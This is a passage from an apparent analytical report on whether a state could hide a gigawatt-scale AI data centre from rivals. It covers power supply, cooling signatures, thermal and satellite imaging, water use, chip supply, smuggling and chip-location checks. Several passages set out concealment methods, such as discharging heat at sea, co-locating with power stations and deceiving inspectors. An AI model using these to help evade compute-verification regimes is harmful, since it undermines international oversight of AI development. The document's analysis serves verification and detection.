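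In exchange, the builder has to hide a power station and its fuel. At 35% efficiency, gas turbines would need about 2.9 gigawatts of gas to generate a steady gigawatt of electricity, or some 6.5 million cubic metres a day. Delivering that much as liquefied gas would take roughly 260 road tankers a day, so in practice the site needs a large pipeline. The builder can bury the pipeline, but the trench dug for it is visible from orbit. The turbines also have to take in outside air and vent hot exhaust. Few manufacturers make them, and some are abroad. For instance, Cleanview lists an order for five large turbines from Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean company. A state that makes its own turbines could keep such an order quiet, but others would have to trust a foreign supplier to do so.

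Another way to evade detection is to put the data centre inside a power station, which Wasil and colleagues list in a table of evasion techniques but do not test. This would be better than building turbines from scratch, because an existing station already has a fuel supply, cooling and a reason to be there. The builder would also need no new high-voltage line. But a station that had been sending a gigawatt to the public grid would now send much less while burning as much fuel as before, and its former customers would need power from elsewhere. The technique would work best at a new station whose normal output outsiders had never known.

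### The Urals photograph

The best evidence that a rival can measure a secret electricity supply without anyone's cooperation comes from the Cold War. *The Decryption of a Picture*, a secret 1967 CIA article by Henry Lowenhaupt, released in 1994, describes how a colleague of his worked out the power supply of Soviet nuclear plants from a magazine photograph. Lowenhaupt took part in the work, so his account is not neutral, but spy-plane photographs later confirmed the main result.

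The CIA wanted to know how much plutonium and enriched uranium the Soviet Union was making. A plant's output is proportional to the electricity it uses, so the agency tried to measure electricity use. Its economists tried to do this by estimating how much power a region generated and subtracting what ordinary customers used. Charles Reeves, who had controlled Boston's electricity supply before joining the CIA, instead studied the power stations and lines around each site. Managers doubted that either method would work.

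The CIA was interested in three sites in the Urals: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk and an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. The Soviet authorities treated the region's electricity supply as a secret, censored everything published about it and restricted travel. The CIA had only two serious overviews of the supply, both written for the German general staff in 1944.

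In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a picture of the Urals power system's control room in Sverdlovsk, from the July issue of the popular Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A diagram of the network covered the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters and cropped the edges, but they had left the pattern of the lines visible.

Reeves had never seen a Soviet control room and did not know its symbols, so he first had to work out what he was looking at. He recognised one long panel as the Kama hydroelectric station because the lines on the wall matched a diagram of the station's connections in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications had also reported two lines running from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could identify the panel at the other end and work outwards from there. He guessed that certain dots stood for generators. One panel had eight dots and another had five,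 which matched the numbers of generators a British delegation had seen at two power stations in 1957.

He spent three months confirming the details and two more working out what they implied. By his own count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He also used pictures from American reconnaissance balloons. In one, the width of the gap through the trees suggested that two power lines ran side by side.

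The censors' own publications revealed some of what they had tried to hide. A book celebrating forty years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of a line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway on his map and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant, instead of Sverdlovsk.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk was receiving 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%, through ten high-voltage lines. He put the supply to Kyshtym's reactor at 150 megawatts, give or take 30%, and the supply to the unidentified complex at up to 100 megawatts. That July an American U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites, but cloud covered Kyshtym. The photographs showed that his estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk was about 10% too high. They also showed that the unidentified complex made and stored nuclear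 weapons, which Reeves could not have learned from its electricity supply.

Verkh Neyvinsk used about 900 megawatts, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of what the reference project would need, so the case is fairly close in scale. But it favoured the CIA, which already knew where the sites were and wanted only their size. The plant's use was also large for the region, equal to about a seventh of the 6,500 megawatts of capacity reported in a later CIA study, *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*. Subtraction might work when the load is that large a share of supply. It is very unlikely to work in a country where a gigawatt is less than a thousandth of average output, because a small error in the national figures would exceed the project's entire demand.

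Reeves's method does not depend on national totals, and it has become easier since. That later CIA study already relied on photographs from aircraft and satellites, and a modern service can trace power lines across a whole country without needing a published photograph of the grid. It could also look for unknown sites using one of his clues, which was that the nuclear complexes appeared on the control-room wall as large substations that no city needed. In 1958 there were three of them. A similar search of China today would find a great many, most of them supplying ordinary factories or commercial data centres, and a careful builder would put its campus where a large substation already had an obvious customer.

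## Waste heat, cooling equipment and water use

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Computing stores no energy, and the light that carries data out through fibre-optic cables removes a negligible amount. The reference project would give off 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts of heat at full load, day and night. Powering it with gas turbines instead of the grid would add far more, because turbines that are 35% efficient release almost 1.9 gigawatts of heat for every gigawatt of electricity they generate.

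The builder could store this heat only briefly. About 14,000 tonnes of water, warming by 10°C, would absorb a gigawatt of heat for ten minutes. That much water would fit in tanks and might hide the heat during a single satellite pass. Storing a day's heat would take two million tonnes, and the builder would then have to cool the water before using it again. Building in a tunnel would not avoid this problem, since the heat must still reach the surface.

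### Cooling towers and air-cooled chillers

Most large data centres pipe heat out of their halls and release it to the outside air through cooling towers or air-cooled chillers. A cooling tower sprays warm water over a packing with a large surface area while a fan on top draws air through it. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, and the rest runs into a basin and returns to the building. An air-cooled chiller uses a sealed refrigerant instead, and its fans blow air over a coil.

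The Federation of American Scientists describes how cooling equipment looks from above. Cooling towers are rectangular blocks in rows or clusters, each with a few large circular openings. Air-cooled chillers resemble shipping containers with a grid of small fans on top. Those at Stargate Abilene have 24 fans each. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, but they typically pass their heat to cooling towers outside.

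Cooling equipment is most revealing when an analyst compares it with the size of the building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10-megawatt AI data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres and needs large cooling machinery that is economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of big towers beside a small building is unusual. A one-megawatt site is much harder to identify because it can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

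### Estimating power from fans

Epoch AI uses a count of this equipment to estimate a site's power. Its researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can shed from features that a satellite can see: its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the area it covers. They then apply a formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

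The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must remove along with the heat from the computers.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit for the site states that 144,480 gallons of water a minute can flow through the towers. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts:

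144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. At 30 megawatts per tower, removing a gigawatt of heat takes about 33 towers. The reference project would need between 33 and 47, depending on how much heat its cooling system had to remove in addition to the computers' heat.

Omaha is one of two cases in which Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and its model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases, Epoch AI could compare the model only with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. If a one-gigawatt estimate had errors of that size, the true figure would be between about 0.85 and 1.3 gigawatts.

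These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers adjusted it after seeing larger errors against the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for the first Colossus range from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

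An analyst who misidentifies the equipment can make a larger error. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower formula to air-cooled condensers, which shed heat without evaporating water, at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. The result, 1.5 gigawatts, was unrealistic enough for a building of that size to reveal the mistake, but a smaller error at an unfamiliar site could easily go unnoticed.

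The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, so an analyst has to estimate their power from substations, generators or chips. The buildings still have to release their heat, and removing a gigawatt with air that warms by 15°C would take a flow of about 55,000 cubic metres a second. At five metres a second, that air would need 11,000 square metres of openings, about one and a half football pitches. A builder could put the openings in the walls of many buildings, where little of them would be visible from directly overhead. A camera looking from the side, or a thermal camera, would be more likely to detect them.

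### Huawei's campus at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, shows how far outsiders can get with this method when they lack detailed permits. The campus has three zones, West, South and North. Clearing began in all three on the same day in October 2023, after an official ceremony, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

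All three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but their roofs differ. In an image from August 2026, one North zone building has three cooling towers and several small chillers, and another has no cooling equipment that the researchers could make out. Two South zone buildings have far more cooling towers and chillers. The equipment in both zones had not changed for at least six months, so the North zone was probably not just waiting for more to be delivered. Because AI servers are so power-dense that they need a lot of cooling, Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips, and excluded it.

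That left four buildings that appeared complete, two in the South zone and two in the West. The researchers used the buildings' cooling equipment to estimate a combined IT power capacity of 286 megawatts.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One was water vapour above the cooling towers, which forms when moist air from a tower mixes with cooler air outside. Another was the coloured traces, or "ghosts", of moving fan blades that Epoch AI also used in Virginia. Epoch AI dates the start of each building as follows:

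| Building | Evidence that it is operating | Date | Total IT power running (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Coloured ghosts on tower fans | June 2025 | 42 |
| 4 (South) | Coloured ghosts; cars parked in front | May 2026 | 87 |
| 5 (South) | Coloured ghosts | August 2026 | 170 |
| 2 (West) | None yet; forecast from a local government announcement | December 2026 | 216 |

The dates for the first three buildings are when the images were taken, so each building may have started somewhat earlier. In an image from March 2026, vapour was visible over some of Building 1's towers. Building 4's towers had no visible vapour and a crane still stood over the building, so the researchers judged that it was not yet running at full capacity.

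The total for all four buildings is 216 megawatts rather than 286 because Epoch AI multiplies their capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider Horinger development area. That percentage comes from a public report, and satellite images could not have shown it. Without it, Epoch AI would have estimated about 224 megawatts for the three running buildings instead of 170.

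To estimate computing capacity, Cottier and Bye combined the dates with figures for Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips start running four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger suggests that a rival could learn a lot about a site it has already found. Using only seven high-resolution images, the researchers distinguished the halls suited to AI from near-identical ones and dated the opening of three buildings to within months. But Huawei, like the owners of the Ulanqab and Zhangbei sites, was not hiding the project. Besides the ceremony and the occupancy figure, the researchers had company documents describing servers for training large models and a local government announcement that Building 2 was complete. Without these sources,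 a rival would have made a similar estimate of cooling capacity but known less about how full the buildings were and what they were for.

Cottier and Bye also searched the main Chinese data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger in computing capacity. The reference project would have about fifteen times Horinger's capacity, so it should have stood out in any of those hubs. Their search is much weaker evidence about the rest of the country.

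### Thermal infrared

Optical satellites need daylight, and they record vapour or moving fans only if the weather and timing are right. Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, so they also work at night. A cooling unit in use is usually warmer than an idle one, so these sensors help analysts judge whether a site is running.

North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon provides a test of thermal imaging at a site whose owner gives outsiders no help. Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* compared 29 images from the American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites, taken between January 2022 and March 2024, with what analysts already knew about the complex's operations. Around the two power reactors, strong heat never appeared when they were known to be shut down, but the heat was sometimes weak or undetectable while they were running. The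 images were more ambiguous around the plants that separate plutonium and enrich uranium, partly because of the surrounding valley and heat-absorbing roofs. A rival can therefore treat strong heat as good evidence that a site is running, but a cool site may be running too.

The reference project would be easier to see because it would give off dozens of times as much heat as the older of the two reactors, which generates only about five megawatts of electricity. The campus would also be large enough to show up in coarse images. Each pixel in a Landsat 8 or 9 thermal image covers a square of ground about 100 metres wide, so a campus the size of Stargate Abilene would fill about 350 pixels.

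Coarse pixels are a bigger problem when an analyst wants to know which building is hot. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* (2017) used Landsat 7, whose thermal pixels are 60 metres across. The satellite's sensor measures the ground together with the air above it, and wind can carry heated air 120 to 150 metres from one Yongbyon reactor to the other. On an AI campus, heated air drifting from a working hall could make an unfinished one look active.

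The British company SatVu now sells sharper thermal images, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, from its HotSat-2 satellite. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* describes images from May 2026 of industrial sites in Cuba, India and Australia. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes another SatVu image at the same resolution, of a site in the United States that uses 700 megawatts, about half the reference project's total power. The technology therefore works on computing sites of roughly this size.

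SatVu's marketing goes further than the research supports. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises investors round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather", but cloud blocks thermal infrared, and Beyond Parallel lists cloud and haze as obstacles. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) notes that HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared. By contrast, satellites that measure sea temperature compare two longer wavelengths to correct for water vapour in the atmosphere, but their images are much coarser. HotSat-2 is therefore better suited to showing which equipment is warm than to measuring exactly how warm it is.

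Analysts need a model to calculate heat output from a temperature, even an accurate one. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes a program that does this for cooling towers with fans. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sponsored the work to help analysts study suspected weapons plants. The program corrects the tower's temperature in a thermal image for the viewing angle, the weather and the tower's materials, using a method from *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, 2009). It then starts with an estimate of the temperature of the water entering the tower, calculates how warm the tower should look, and adjusts the estimate until the result matches the corrected temperature. This gives the heat output, but only if the analyst knows or can estimate the weather and the flow of water.

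To check the model, the agency paid for measurements at towers on the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear complex. With the fans off, water passing through one tower cooled by an average of 0.81°C, and the model predicted 0.73°C. The typical error in a single prediction was 0.72°C, almost as large as the average cooling. This was a hard test because the tower was shedding little heat.

Researchers at Savannah River have also estimated heat from ordinary photographs of vapour plumes (Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues, 2023, *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*). Sobecki, Deschaine and d’Entremont (2024) report that an earlier model from the laboratory captured average heat output but could not accurately predict individual cases. Weather explains some of the difficulty. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* describes six field studies of much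 larger towers at an American nuclear power station, in which simulations of the plumes worked well in steady, known weather, but less well for small plumes or in gusty wind. A rival that photographed a site for months could average out some of these errors, but an estimate from a single picture would be unreliable.

The operator can also change what a sensor detects. Aleman and Garrett note that suspected weapons plants often run their cooling towers for long periods with the fans off while warm water still circulates. This would remove the coloured ghosts, but a campus at full load would need many more towers to shed its heat that way. Insulation can cool the outside of a building. Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor* reports that after a new outer structure went up around the reactor, the building looked cooler than its surroundings in a Landsat image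 even while the reactor was running. The same image still showed the warm water that the reactor was releasing into the river.

A thermal search of a whole country would also find many other hot sites. A power station that burns fuel at 40% efficiency releases 1.5 gigawatts of heat for each gigawatt of electricity, so any large one gives off at least as much heat as the reference project. Steelworks and smelters are hot too, and a builder could add fake heat sources. Thermal images are therefore much better for checking a suspected campus than for finding one.

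### Water

Cooling towers need a steady supply of water to replace what evaporates. Evaporating a kilogram of water at 25°C takes about 2.44 million joules, so getting rid of a gigawatt this way takes:

1,000,000,000 W ÷ 2,440,000 J/kg ≈ 410 kg per second

This is about 35,000 tonnes a day, or as much as 240,000 people use at home at 150 litres each. In practice, some of the heat warms the air directly, which reduces evaporation a little. But operators must also drain and replace some water to stop minerals building up. If they drained one tonne for every three that evaporated, the site would take in about 47,000 tonnes a day for each gigawatt of heat.

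The supply could come from a river intake, a group of wells or a city's water system, and a satellite might show the pumping station or the trench for the pipe. An ordinary pipe about 60 centimetres across could carry 47,000 tonnes a day at two metres a second, and the builder could bury it. Records are more revealing than these physical signs. The Omaha permit, for example, contained enough information for outsiders to calculate the cooling capacity of a whole building. A plant that returns warm water to a river may also need a discharge permit, and ACHR News' *A Solution for Thermal Pollution* explains that such permits can limit the water's temperature, its rise above the intake temperature, or both. A state could withhold these records, as it could electricity records, but its water engineers would still know how much water the site took.

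Air-cooled chillers avoid this demand for water, but the campus would need many more machines. At Colossus 2, the 119 chillers that SemiAnalysis counted could cool roughly 200 megawatts, so a gigawatt would take about 600. If each had 24 fans, like those at Abilene, the builder would have to hide more than 14,000 fans, compared with 66 on Omaha-style cooling towers. Air cooling also tends to use more power, according to Epoch AI. If it raised the reference project's peak PUE from 1.2 to 1.4, for example, the project would need another 200 megawatts. The builder would therefore have to choose between hiding a water supply and hiding a larger field of machines and a larger supply of electricity.

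A site beside a river or the sea could do without either by pumping cold water through heat exchangers and returning it warmer. This takes far more water than evaporation. Removing a gigawatt of heat would take about 24 cubic metres a second if the water warmed by 10°C, and the warm outflow could show up in thermal images. In early 2022, Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* found a semicircle of open water around the reactor's discharge pipe in an otherwise frozen river. Teague and colleagues cite a South Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 megawatts, where satellites could track the warm water up to 100 kilometres from the outlet. That plant releases its water at the surface, where it is easiest to see.

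Releasing heat deep in a strong current would hide it much better. Teague and colleagues studied data centres on the seabed and estimated the warming of the water above them from this relationship:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of the water × current speed × width of the site × mixing depth)

They treat a rise of 0.3°C as small enough to disappear among natural variations in sea temperature. If 200 megawatts were released across a width of 100 metres and mixed to a depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the rise to that level, and most open coasts have faster currents. By the same formula, a gigawatt would need either a current of about 0.83 metres a second or outlets spread across 500 metres. A lake or sheltered bay would be a poor choice. Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 megawatts would warm still water by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer,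 and a gigawatt would warm it nearly seven times as much.

A state with a suitable coast could therefore keep its computers on land and release their heat at sea with little risk of detection by thermal satellites. It would not need rows of cooling towers, which are the main evidence in Epoch AI's method. But it would need intake and outlet pipes each about four metres across, or several smaller ones, to carry 24 cubic metres of seawater per second at a speed of two metres per second. A rival would be most likely to spot the pipes while ships and dredgers were laying them.

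## Chip production and shipments

Even if a state could hide the campus's waste heat, it would still have to obtain about 480,000 Blackwell chips, or a larger number of weaker ones. The deliveries would attract little attention, since 6,700 cabinets are not much freight for an industrial country. But only a few companies can make such chips. A rival that doesn't know where the campus is or what it looks like can still estimate how many chips these companies produce, subtract those that known customers own, and investigate where the rest went.

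### Why chips can be counted

In an AI chip, logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a dense layer of wiring joins them into one package. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that few companies can do each job. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex.

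Chip companies do not consistently publish exact sales, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this mainly from the companies' reported revenue and estimates of average chip prices. Most of its 90% confidence intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure. According to its *AI chip components documentation*, Epoch AI also calculates how much memory, packaging and logic those chips would have required and compares the result with estimates of what the suppliers produced. A large secret production run would therefore have to be missing from both the sales and component figures.

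### Subtracting the known owners

The next step is to assign the chips to owners. This is easiest when a company publishes a lot about itself. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, disclosed that it had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI divided the added power by the added chips:

290,000 kW ÷ 197,000 chips ≈ 1.47 kW per chip

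An H100 server needs almost exactly this much power per chip once other computing equipment is included, so the researchers concluded that nearly all the new chips were H100s or the closely related H200s. They have less evidence about bigger customers. Nvidia says only that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. Epoch AI raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13% because the lower figure did not fit Meta's spending. Two percentage points of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 would be about 460,000 H100e, more than a third of the reference project.

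Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to set a rough limit on hidden capacity. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, they report, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, which leaves:

20.2 million − 15.7 million − 1.12 million ≈ 3.4 million

They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. That figure is a judgment, since they do not list the owners that further tracing would find. Possible owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects sponsored by foreign governments, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in 2025.

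Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for "chips" are in H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies hold just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, which is consistent with 1.12 million out of 20.2 million. The traced total can also be calculated in H100e. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the 20.2 million, or about 14.3 million, and adding about 550,000 for xAI and 850,000 for CoreWeave gives 15.7 million.

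The size of the site that the missing chips could fill depends on whether they are counted as physical chips or as H100 equivalents (H100e). A million Blackwell chips would need about 2.1 gigawatts of IT power, but a million H100e would be only 400,000 Blackwells, which would need 0.83 gigawatts. A million older H100s would need almost 1.5 gigawatts. In each case, the missing chips could fill a site of roughly the reference project's size, so the ledger alone cannot rule one out.

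This upper limit is also imprecise. An error of 5% in the world total would add or remove another million H100e, and Epoch AI's margins of error are wider than that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it grew at that pace throughout 2026 and the untraced share stayed at 5%, the untraced remainder would reach about 2.6 million H100e by the end of the year, enough for two reference projects.

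A more basic problem is that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not where they are or who uses them. An American company could let a secret government project use a tenth of its chips, and they would still count as traced. For China, Epoch AI does not divide the total among individual owners. The untraced remainder is therefore a reasonable upper limit for a builder that has to buy chips without the suppliers' knowledge, but a state whose own companies already have chips could exceed it.

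### The share of Huawei's chips a campus would need

For China, the better question is whether a secret campus would leave enough chips for everyone else. Huawei's campus at Horinger gives a ratio of chips to power. Cottier and Bye estimate that it runs about 113,000 Ascend chips on 170 megawatts, a power figure that rests on its cooling equipment. At the same ratio:

113,000 ÷ 170 MW × 1,000 MW ≈ 665,000 chips

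About 93% of Horinger's chips are 910Cs, Huawei's best model of 2025, and the rest are older 910Bs. A gigawatt campus with the same mix would need about 618,000 910Cs. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 by the end of March 2026, so the campus would take 68% of them. Horinger has about 105,000 more, which would leave about 184,000 for every other customer in China, including Huawei's campus at Wuhu, which Cottier and Bye think may have slightly more computing capacity than Horinger.

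The confidence interval for Horinger's computing capacity runs from less than half to 1.7 times the central estimate, and the estimate of chips per gigawatt could be off by a similar factor. Even at the low end, the campus would need about 300,000 chips, almost three times as many as Horinger has. Matching the reference project's computing capacity would take the full 1.7 million chips, more than the 1.5 million 910Bs and 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026.

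Production is growing, however. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. SemiAnalysis gives a separate figure of 805,000 for 2025. By the end of 2026, a campus with 665,000 chips would need only about a quarter of all the Ascends Huawei had made since the start of 2024.

That comparison makes the project look easier to supply than it would be, because half of the 2026 chips are 950PRs, which probably have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a user's request, which depends less on fast memory. Only about 750,000 of the year's chips have HBM, and a gigawatt campus at Horinger's ratio would need almost 90% of them.

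Memory supply also allows outsiders to estimate China's chip output. Before American export controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei's output of chips with HBM will depend on how much HBM Chinese factories can make and smugglers can bring in. Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of the 2026 chips.

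A rival would look for signs of a shortage among Huawei's known customers, such as finished data halls standing idle for lack of chips or companies suddenly renting more computing abroad. But Chinese companies are short of chips anyway, and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expects the shortage to grow as demand rises. A rival could therefore easily mistake the effects of a secret campus for the effects of export controls. American policy could also end the shortage. CFR considers a case in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in a year. Those chips would supply about three million H100e, enough for two and a half reference projects.

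### Smuggled chips

Since late 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have met some of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be enough for a little over half of the reference project, and the upper bound would be more than enough for all of it.

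Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling to China and combined them. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100e, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get 530,000 H100e. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each sells, which gave 700,000 H100e. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI puts this between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

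ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100e, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its agreement with the other estimate is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be, because both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

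In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gave a much higher figure, citing SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Assuming this refers to IT power, it corresponds to about 1 million H100e if all the chips are H100s, or 1.8 million if all are Blackwells. On this estimate, smugglers have already moved enough hardware for a project the size of the reference project, although it is spread among many buyers.

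Gathering enough chips for the reference project in one place would require a larger operation than any on Epoch AI's list. The largest case there involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company in another country. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips, a sixth of what the project would need. The prosecutors allege that the company buying the servers did not have the capacity to store or use them. Proxy buyers often lack this capacity, which an observer can detect by comparing a company's orders with its buildings. Authorities may also know about a scheme long before the public does. In this case, the US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before the indictment appeared.

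Trade statistics can also point to smuggled chips. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100e. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company data to trace restricted chips to buyers including universities.

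Both investigations depend on China publishing records that expose the trade. A state running a secret project could keep its purchases out of public tenders and the servers out of its customs figures. In the Malaysian case, there would then have been no gap between the two countries' figures.

### Rented chips and chips taken from companies

Smuggling is only one of China's sources. ChinaTalk estimates the country's total supply as follows:

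| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are a poor basis for a secret project, because a foreign operator controls the building and can see who is paying. But the state could use them indirectly, by moving companies' ordinary work to rented chips in Malaysia and taking over the chips those companies had been using at home. This might barely hurt the companies.

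About 1.8 million H100e of the total are in China. The reference project would need 1.2 million, so the state would have to take two-thirds of China's supply, drawing on every major company and many incompatible kinds of chip. This would be hard to hide from the companies' customers and competitors. A gigawatt project of Horinger's quality would need about 480,000 H100e, or roughly a quarter of the supply. That is more plausible, particularly if the state began by claiming a share of new production instead of stripping data centres already in use.

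ChinaTalk also reports an independent estimate of how much computing China would need to train and run its known AI models. It too came to about 2.8 million H100e. Comparing the two estimates could in principle reveal hidden capacity, because chips in a secret project would add to supply but not to the computing that the known models need. But the supply estimate has a range of three million H100e, so the comparison could miss a secret project with 1.2 million.

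A builder could also accumulate chips slowly before it had anywhere to put them. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out Nvidia's unsold inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and chips normally go into use some time after they are sold. Cottier and Bye assume a delay of four months for Huawei. CoreWeave has installed tens of thousands of chips within weeks of getting access to a building, because idle chips cost so much. If a buyer's chips have not appeared at any known site after a year, a rival has good reason to investigate.

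### Inspections and location checks

A seller can track its chips more easily than an outside analyst can, because it knows what it shipped and can ask to see it. Nvidia inspects some large orders. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order, arranged by a broker for a Chinese appliance company, that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff.

The clearest result concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but nobody has proved this, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. The case shows that an on-site count can reveal a shortfall about a tenth the size of the reference project.

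Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites reporting on smugglers who were warned of a visit and disguised other servers as the ones they had already sent to China. A state would not admit a foreign vendor to a secret campus at all.

A remote location check avoids the need for a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds of the challenge must come from a chip no more than 500 kilometres away. The check can show that a chip is where its owner claims, but it cannot find one that is disconnected from the internet, as the chips on a secret campus probably would be. The vendor would still notice if hundreds of thousands of chips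 stopped replying.

A licensing system could also cover disconnected chips, which would stop working or slow down unless their operators regularly loaded a new licence from the vendor. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for monitoring AI under an international agreement. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and three include this kind of licensing. These remain proposals, and a feature added to new chips would not necessarily apply to the millions already sold.

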